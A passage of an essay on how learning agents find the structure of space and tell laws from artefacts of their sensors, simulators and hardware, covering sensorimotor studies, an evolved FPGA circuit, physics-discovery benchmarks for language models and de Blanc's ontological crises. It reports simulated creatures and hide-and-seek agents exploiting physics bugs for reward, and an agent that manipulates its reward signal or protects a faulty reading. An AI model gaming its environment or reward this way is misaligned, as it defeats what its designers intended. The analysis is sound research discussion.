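In a follow-up paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tried a more robust version on a virtual rat's head. It had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. A random code mixed these 90 signals into 300 inputs, and another turned 300 motor outputs into 16 controls, six to move the head and five for each eye. Nine light sources made up the surroundings.

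The algorithm found *m* = 14, because a pupil and its eyelids both only regulate how much light enters and so count once per eye. It also found *b* = 35 and *e* = 27, the latter because each of the nine lights could move in three directions. That gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct value. The algorithm also worked out six motor commands that move the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had moved the head, gaze and eyelids without coordination.

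If the nine lights could also have brightened and dimmed together, the count would have been seven. An agent could still distinguish brightness by trying its movements in different orders. Squinting and turning have the same combined effect in either order, but the order of two turns about different axes generally changes the head's final position. Philipona and colleagues were still working on a test of this kind, which would also separate translations from rotations.

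The count depends on what the agent and its surroundings can do. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could only rotate in place, with two movable eyes and three lights on a sphere around it. Here the correct values are 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. The head is in ordinary three-dimensional space but can compensate only for rotations.

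They also found that the counting was reliable when the largest movement was a millionth of a degree, but got worse as movements grew. The inputs don't change in proportion to large movements, so the variation curves into extra directions, and a method that looks for straight directions miscounts. A method designed for curved data got *m* and *b* wrong every time and *e* right in only about 40% of trials. They suspected that this was because nearly all the variation lay along a few directions, and proposed that the agent choose its movements to spread the variation more evenly. The simulations are stronger evidence for the principle than for the method, because no robot can move by a millionth of a degree.

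### What a change of sensors leaves alone

Suppose someone replaces an agent's sensors with others that deliver the same information in a different code. Every reading may change, but if two situations (each a motor command together with a state of the surroundings) gave the same reading as each other on the old sensors, they still do on the new ones. Philipona and colleagues prove that nothing else about the link between commands and readings survives every change of code. If the same situations share a reading on two sets of sensors, the two sets differ only in their code.

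Their example is a light sensor of unknown make in a world with one small lamp. Its readings depend on how it was built, but they are equal at all points equally far from the lamp. That pattern of equal readings is structural if we compare only sensors that carry the same information. A sensor that responds to less, as a colour-blind eye does, gives equal readings in situations that other sensors can distinguish.

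In *Subjective physics*, Brette (2013) asks what an organism could learn if it knew nothing about its own sensors, and quotes a thought experiment by O'Regan and Noë. Engineers are steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the connections in the cable, so the dials no longer make sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers should be able to work out which controls move the vessel and which lights on the panel belong to which sensors.

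There are still things an agent can't learn. Brette describes a robot with two microphones on its head, which hears every sound twice with a short delay. If the robot doesn't know which microphone is on which side, it can't use the delay to tell whether the source is to the left or the right. If it can turn its head and sense the head's position, it can learn the position at which the delay vanishes, and for the robot, that position is the direction of the source. It can never learn the direction in degrees. To learn that one source is twice as far round as another, it has to turn to face the nearer one, then repeat the same turn and find that it faces the other.

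An agent can therefore describe displacements only in units of its own body, but it can recognise a repeated displacement even if those units are very uneven. For example, a light sensor might slide along a track inside an agent, with a gauge that reads 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 at five equally spaced points. If the surroundings shift by the distance between neighbouring points, the sensor now sees at 4 what it saw at 1, and at 9 what it saw at 4. The agent records the pairs 1→4, 4→9, 9→16 and 16→25. If the same shift happens later in a completely different scene, the agent will record the same list.

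Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, simulated a two-dimensional agent of this type. It had nine light-sensitive cells on a movable retina and eight gauges that gave distorted readings of the retina's position. After compiling 8,281 such lists in surroundings with 200 lights, the agent could recognise that a triangle or a star had undergone the same displacement as a circle. In pilot runs where the surroundings also stretched as they moved, the lists had less than 3% as many pairs and differed from scene to scene, so the agent could have discarded them by a simple rule.

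*Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) takes a related approach to a simulated arm that carries a retina. The agent looks for constraints on its experience that stay the same whatever the surroundings contain. It arrives at a map of the retina's possible positions and orientations, a plane combined with a circle, without assuming that space exists.

Recent programs get more help from their designers. In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025), an agent on a square grid can step forward or turn right by 90°. It learned to represent its headings as points on a circle and its position on a separate map, where its position stayed fixed as it turned, but the designers had built in the circle. *MIRROR* (2026) learns from recorded robot data how symmetries act on camera images and motor commands, and represents the symmetries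 themselves by fixed matrices. Such programs learn how a particular body encodes a given geometry. The algorithm for the virtual rat also had to find the geometry, though in a far simpler world.

### Does the method assume the line it is meant to find?

Steps 2 and 3 describe what happens when only the body moves and when only the surroundings move. To apply these descriptions, an agent seems to need to know already where its body ends, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

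Philipona and colleagues avoid the circle by defining the cases through the agent's own output. In their algorithm, "only the surroundings move" means that the inputs change while the motor command stays constant, much as Poincaré defined outside changes as those without muscular sensations. The agent therefore doesn't need to know where its skin is. In their 2003 letter, they also suggest that the notions of body and environment may result from a brain's attempt to explain, with as few parameters as possible, how its inputs depend on its outputs.

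This answers the charge of circularity, but it separates what obeys the agent's commands from what doesn't, which is different from separating hardware from the world. An agent's shadow obeys its commands as reliably as its limbs do. If a sensor inverts every fifth reading, its output changes while the command stays constant, so the algorithm attributes the fault to the surroundings. The same happens if a muscle tires, because the model of the rat assumes that the same command always puts the body in the same position.

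The agent also can't keep its surroundings still during step 2, but it can return to its starting command after each movement and discard the trial if its original inputs don't return. This catches most outside changes, but not one that happens to reverse in time with the agent.

Even if an agent can distinguish itself from its surroundings, the changes it can compensate for need not be movements in space. Terekhov and O'Regan describe an agent with a single hair cell that vibrates in response to sound. The agent can't move, but it can change the cell's stiffness, and so the pitch the cell responds to best. When a chord shifts up by a tone, the agent can retune the cell to restore its earlier responses. It will discover displacements that are the same for every chord, and a fixed medium, the musical scale, in which chords move.

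Terekhov and O'Regan call this notion of space incorrect, but the agent is right about everything it can test, since pitches do form a line and shifts of pitch combine as shifts along a line do. It would be wrong only if it concluded that notes take up room. Terekhov and O'Regan also suggest that our own space may have further dimensions that we perceive as something else because we can't make the matching movements, or that there may be no physical space at all. The hair-cell agent makes the first possibility easier to understand, but it isn't evidence for either, because an agent in real space would make the same discoveries about movement.

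### Swapping the parts

To find a fault in a sensor, an agent has to vary the sensor while the world stays the same. Suppose one thermometer reads 20° in the kitchen and another reads 15° in the cellar. The difference could come from the rooms or the thermometers. If you swap the thermometers, the first reads 13° in the cellar and the second reads 22° in the kitchen. The second thermometer therefore reads 2° higher than the first in both rooms, and the kitchen reads 7° warmer than the cellar on either thermometer.

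This assumes that the rooms haven't changed in the meantime and that each reading is the true temperature *w* plus a fixed error *h* of the instrument. Even then, exchanging instruments shows only how their errors differ, not any error they all share. If you add 3° to both errors and subtract 3° from both temperatures, all four readings stay the same. With ten thermometers in ten rooms, the same change would leave all hundred readings unaltered.

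To find the shared error, you need something that responds to temperature in another way, such as a dish of water that freezes. An alloy that shrank differently would have helped the inhabitants of Poincaré's heated sphere for the same reason.

An agent that is a program can run a copy of itself on another machine and compare the results. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and got inconsistent results after he began using a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor. The chip lacked a few entries in a table it used for division. Machines with the previous processor did not make the mistake, but every Pentium he tried did, so comparing Pentiums only with each other would not have revealed it.

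Nicely could have found this particular error without a second make of processor, by multiplying the result of the division by the divisor and checking that he got back the number he started with. That must be true in any world and on any machine. An agent can therefore use necessary facts to test its hardware, because a machine that seems to violate one must be at fault. Laws of nature are less convenient tests, since an agent that finds a violation may have misjudged the law.

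In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a fact is objective if it stays the same under certain transformations, and that the wider the range of transformations it survives, the more objective it is. He thought we can't list the right transformations in advance and have to discover them as science proceeds. An embedded agent is in the same position, because it learns only gradually which parts of itself it can exchange.

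Invariance alone is too easy to achieve, since a gauge stuck at zero gives the same reading in every room. *Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026) therefore defines an interventional invariant by two conditions. A model's observable predictions must stay the same when we describe the system differently, and they must change lawfully when somebody intervenes on the system. The stuck gauge fails the second condition because heating the room doesn't change its reading.

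### Randomised worlds

Engineers have long used variation to train programs in simulators. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a program to locate objects, using only simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The pictures looked nothing like photographs, but the program located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Because the textures and lighting kept changing, it had to depend on features such as shape. If each simulator is an imperfect realisation of the real world's laws, the engineers were training the program on many realisations so that it could not rely on the artefacts of any one.

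Martin Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) built a small test in which the artefact is the better guide during training. A program has to sort handwritten digits into low and high, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label correctly at most 75% of the time. Each digit also has one of two colours, which predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one set of training pictures and 90% in the other. A program trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, and was right only 17% of the time on new pictures in which colour predicted the wrong label 90% of the time. A program trained to favour features that were equally reliable in both training sets was right 67% of the time on the new pictures.

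The method depended on colour being right 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. If colour had been right 85% of the time in both, it would have looked as dependable as shape, just as two thermometers with the same error look correct because they agree. Randomised training likewise removes only the artefacts that the engineers varied, whether deliberately or by luck.

These engineers are also outside the worlds they vary. They can change a simulator's physics or run it on a different computer, and the program they are training keeps what it has already learned. An agent that has always lived in one world can build new sensors, think with different chips and compare findings with agents of a very different design. But these sensors, chips and agents are all made of that world's matter, so they all run on the same substrate.

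## What happens when a learner takes an artefact for a law?

Researchers can move a learning system to a new chip, or correct an error in the simulator it learned in, and see what stops working.

### A circuit that fitted one chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real FPGA, a chip whose logic cells and connections can be reconfigured. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any external components (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). This is hard because one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a thousandth of a second, while a logic cell responds within billionths of a second.

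Slides by McDaniel with the same title as the paper give the settings. Each generation had 50 configurations of 1,800 bits. The best one survived unchanged, and the other 49 were offspring. The fittest configuration was expected to have twice as many offspring as the median one. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per configuration. After thousands of generations, the circuit could tell the tones apart.

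A few cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when they were held at a constant value. They presumably acted through something that wiring diagrams don't show, such as the power supply.

Engineers normally treat such a chip as a digital machine. A clock gives the voltages time to settle, so the next pattern of 0s and 1s depends only on the present one, and reading voltages as digits is a factor map. Without a clock, small differences in voltage and timing affect what happens next. Evolution kept whatever worked on this chip, including a circuit that relied on those differences as if they were laws. The circuit made more mistakes in another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over roughly the range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Testing every configuration on several chips, much as engineers train programs in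 randomised simulators, would have eliminated circuits that depended on one chip's quirks.

### Energy from arithmetic

Simulated creatures have exploited errors in the programs that ran them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that evolution often exposed bugs nobody had noticed. In some well-known cases, creatures gained energy from numerical errors by twitching or knocking parts of their bodies together. Others gained it by sinking slightly into the floor between two time steps, which made the simulator push them out too hard.

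A simulated spring shows how arithmetic can create energy. Let *x* be its displacement, *v* its velocity and ω its angular frequency. The simplest method of simulation advances both by a short time Δ*t*:

*x*′ = *x* + *v*Δ*t*,  *v*′ = *v* − ω²*x*Δ*t*.

The energy per unit mass is *E* = (*v*² + ω²*x*²)/2. If you put in the new values, the mixed terms cancel and leave

*E*′ = (1 + ω²Δ*t*²)*E*.

A real spring without friction keeps its energy, but this one gains some at every step.

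| | Steps per swing | Energy gained per swing |
|---|---|---|
| Slow spring (ωΔ*t* = 0.01) | 628 | 6.5% |
| The same spring with half the time step | 1,257 | 3.2% |
| A spring ten times as fast, with the original time step | 63 | 87% |

Fast vibration gains a creature far more energy from the simulation than slow movement does, so selection for speed would favour creatures that twitch. If the programmer then switches to a simulation method that conserves energy, a creature that relies on the extra energy can no longer move as it did. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, such stories rarely reach the scientific literature because researchers fix the bug and carry on.

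In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The agents went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. *AgentGarten* (2026) cites the study as finding that hiders built shelters out of boxes after roughly 25 million games, and seekers began using ramps to get in after another 75 million.

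Later the agents found flaws in the physics. An agent could propel itself wherever it stood, even on a box it was holding, so a seeker could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. Hiders learned to force ramps out of the playing area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact. OpenAI did not change the simulator, and riding boxes worked until the hiders learned to lock the boxes in place first.

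### Has the learner made a mistake?

The twitching creature has experienced only one world, where a fast spring gains energy according to an exact formula that holds everywhere. One could therefore say that only the engineers made a mistake, because they wanted a world that conserves energy and programmed one that doesn't. If a trace of the substrate can count as a law of the world that runs on it, it is hard to say what the creature should have learned instead.

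This seems right about the simulated creatures and the hide-and-seek agents. Their behaviour suited their own world and implied nothing about any other. When a programmer corrects the code, the creatures fail because their world has changed.

The defence doesn't work for Thompson's circuit, because its world is ours. Our world contains other chips and colder rooms, and the quirks of a hundred cells are not among its laws. The defence also wouldn't cover a creature that could reason and concluded that no world could conserve energy, since nothing it had seen supported that conclusion.

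A learner can also predict everything in its training perfectly and still give wrong answers to other questions about the same world. Its lack of experience with other worlds doesn't excuse these errors, because they are about the world it was trained on.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a learner of this kind. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time in systems outside its training data.

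Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton's theory explains the ellipses and answers questions that have nothing to do with predicting the next position. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's theory, Vafa and colleagues tested its *inductive bias*, which is how a learner generalises from a few examples when they fit more than one answer.

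1. Choose a simple function of the state that Newton's theory uses, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Train a copy of the model further on 100 values of that function.
3. Record what the copy predicts for other orbits.
4. Repeat with other functions until there are 100 retrained copies, and compare their predictions.

If the model works with Newtonian states, any one copy should make nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state. Instead, a copy often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

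In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues retrained the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our solar system, and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the rest poorly. They also retrained it on thousands of simulated systems, then had a program search for a formula that matched its force predictions in each of five samples. Newton's formula is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *r* is the distance between the two bodies. The search returned a different formula for each sample, and three of the five did not contain *r*. When they gave a simple lookup method the true states, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

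The paper concludes that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas alone don't establish this, because a search program has to return a formula even when the predictions follow no simple one. But the formulas do show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

A test with the board game Othello shows more clearly what a model may learn instead. Vafa and colleagues retrained a model that had learned to predict moves so that it would reconstruct the board. Its boards were often wrong, yet they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The original training had rewarded the model for predicting moves, and boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for that purpose. Grouping such boards together is an artefact of the training task, since a task that depended on the pieces would have forced the model to distinguish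 them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with orbits partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own random code. Before training, the codes of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model had to learn from the data which positions are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit appeared in its codes as four blurred clouds. The model therefore couldn't reliably work out the distances it needed to work out gravity.

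They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which kept small errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions the model could see. Newton's laws need only two. If *r*₀ is the previous position, *r*₁ the present one and *a* the acceleration due to gravity at *r*₁, the next position is approximately

*r*₂ = 2*r*₁ − *r*₀ + *a*Δ*t*².

A model that sees only *r*₀ and *r*₁ therefore has to compute something equivalent to *a*. The table shows how much of each quantity's variation Liu and colleagues could recover from the model's internal activity.

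| Positions the model can see | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The model with the longer memory predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training it to predict accurately therefore didn't favour Newton's law. The ellipse is not an artefact of the model's hardware, since the simulated planets do move in ellipses, but it would give poor predictions in a system with two heavy stars.

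Liu and colleagues showed that the encoding matters, but their evidence for a Newtonian model is less direct than it looks. Vafa and colleagues point out that a quantity can be read from a network without the network using it, so they tested the model on new tasks. Also, all the stars in Liu and colleagues' simulated orbits had the same mass, so their model never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

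### Language models in worlds with other laws

The orbit model started with no knowledge of physics. A large language model has been trained on many physics texts, so it could wrongly apply the familiar laws in a world with different ones.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in such worlds. It turns 12 laws of physics, including those of gravitation and radioactive decay, into 108 altered versions by changing an operation or an exponent. For example, gravity might fall off with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The units of the constants are adjusted so that both sides of each equation still have the same units. A model chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, receives the result, and eventually submits a formula. In the harder settings, the unknown law is one part of a larger system whose other equations the model knows.

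| Correct formulas | Easiest setting | Hardest setting | Average of all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 29.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 13.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.1% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

A model that only recites the textbook law scores zero, so the better models were doing more than that. But the scores alone don't show whether the wrong answers were familiar laws or bad guesses. Zheng and colleagues report one behaviour that could lead a model to mistake an approximation for a law. Stronger models did slightly worse when they could write and run code, with GPT-5 falling from 72.9% to 69.6%. They seem to have stopped looking for a better formula and used the code to refine one that already fitted fairly well.

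These models are more than a year old, and newer tests are harder. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. A model places test particles, observes their motion, and submits a program that predicts how they move and a written explanation. The strongest of 11 models passed about half the worlds, and consistently failed where the explanation involved something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

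Wiemann and colleagues tell their models at the start that the laws may differ from ours. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes altered worlds in everyday language, without technical terms, to make it harder to rely on textbook physics. In one of these worlds, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart stops the moment you stop pushing it. A model that predicts the cart will keep rolling is applying the physics of our world.

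In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 current models, one at a time, in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. In 14 versions of the room, one law was different, and the models had no warning of this. Each model had up to 100 turns to push, throw and lift things or build instruments. A report counted as a discovery only if it identified the altered law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

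In one room, a force drives a red ball northward, but pushing or throwing any object suspends the force for ten counts. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash both saw the red ball start moving again for no apparent reason. Astra postponed its planned experiment, measured the delay and found the law, while Gemini carried on with its planned tests.

Yang and colleagues then told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each room, and its success rate rose to 28.6%. Part of its difficulty was therefore that it did not suspect a different law or know where to look, but it still failed in most runs with this help. Astra also did worse when it could not build instruments, with a success rate of only 4.8%.

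Some models made the opposite mistake and reported altered laws in a room with normal physics. Across all 12 models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this room because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek Flash, for example, reported that a grey tile had less friction, based on a ball rolling further on it. The ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

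These scores depend on a strict judge, which is itself a language model. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, but the judge rated none of its reports as adequately supported. Astra also reviewed every model's instrument designs, and its own attempts to build instruments failed least often. That may reflect better designs, but a different reviewer would have made the comparison more reliable.

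### When a goal refers to an artefact

A learner that only makes predictions can replace a bad model with a better one and carry on. An agent with a goal may not be able to, because its goal may refer to things that the better model no longer contains. This situation is called an *ontological crisis*. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and it needs a new way to tell whether it is succeeding.

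Designers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal that refers only to its own inputs, as AIXI's does with its reward. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for that, which the agent might manipulate.

He proposes a way to translate the goal for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action *x*, the world moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a symbol that depends on that state. Let *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ be the tables of these probabilities in the old and new models, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ the tables that link states to symbols. The procedure looks for two translations. One, φ, turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. The other, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, although it need not be an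 exact inverse. They should satisfy the following conditions as nearly as possible:

- Translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give what the new model predicts: φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ ≈ *T*₁ˣ.
- The same should hold in the other direction: φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ *T*₀ˣ.
- Both models should predict the same symbols after translation: *A*₀φ ≈ *A*₁ and *A*₁φ⁻¹ ≈ *A*₀.

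A program measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from relying on the approximate probabilities when the other set is correct. It searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total divergence. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the translation his program found and the values that translation gives for two goals: the agent's own, and a different goal of standing on the third of the four old squares.

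| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square it translates into | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal is old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal is old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still heads for the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the program found several solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs.

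The procedure can also leave an agent with nothing to aim for. Suppose an agent wants to be at rest in the ether. Its old model has two states, rest and motion, and its actions are to wait or to switch between them, but no reading depends on which state it is in. Its new model has no ether and only one state. Let φ give that state the probability *p* of being the old state of rest. The only mismatch left is proportional to

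−ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = ½. The one remaining state therefore has half the value of being at rest, whatever the agent does, and the agent becomes indifferent between all its actions.

Translating an agent's goal into a new model can preserve a reference to an artefact of the agent's own hardware when it shouldn't. An example is the lamp whose sensor repeats 1 1 1 1 0. The agent wants the lamp to be on, and its old model says that the lamp goes off at every fifth step. It can restart the cycle with a button, which it presses after every fourth reading. Its designers then give it the correct model, in which the lamp is always on, the sensor inverts every fifth reading and the button restarts the sensor. Both models cycle through five states, with the same symbols and the same button effects. The procedure therefore matches their states perfectly, and assigns the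 state in which the sensor misreads the low value of the state in which the lamp was off.

The agent therefore goes on pressing the button to protect a reading, although the lamp was never off. This is close to what de Blanc wanted to avoid when he rejected goals about inputs. It happens because he requires a translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. In this example, a fault in the lamp and a fault in the sensor differ only in their names. A second sensor would make the models differ in structure, but it would also give the agent new symbols, and de Blanc's procedure works only if both models use the same symbols.
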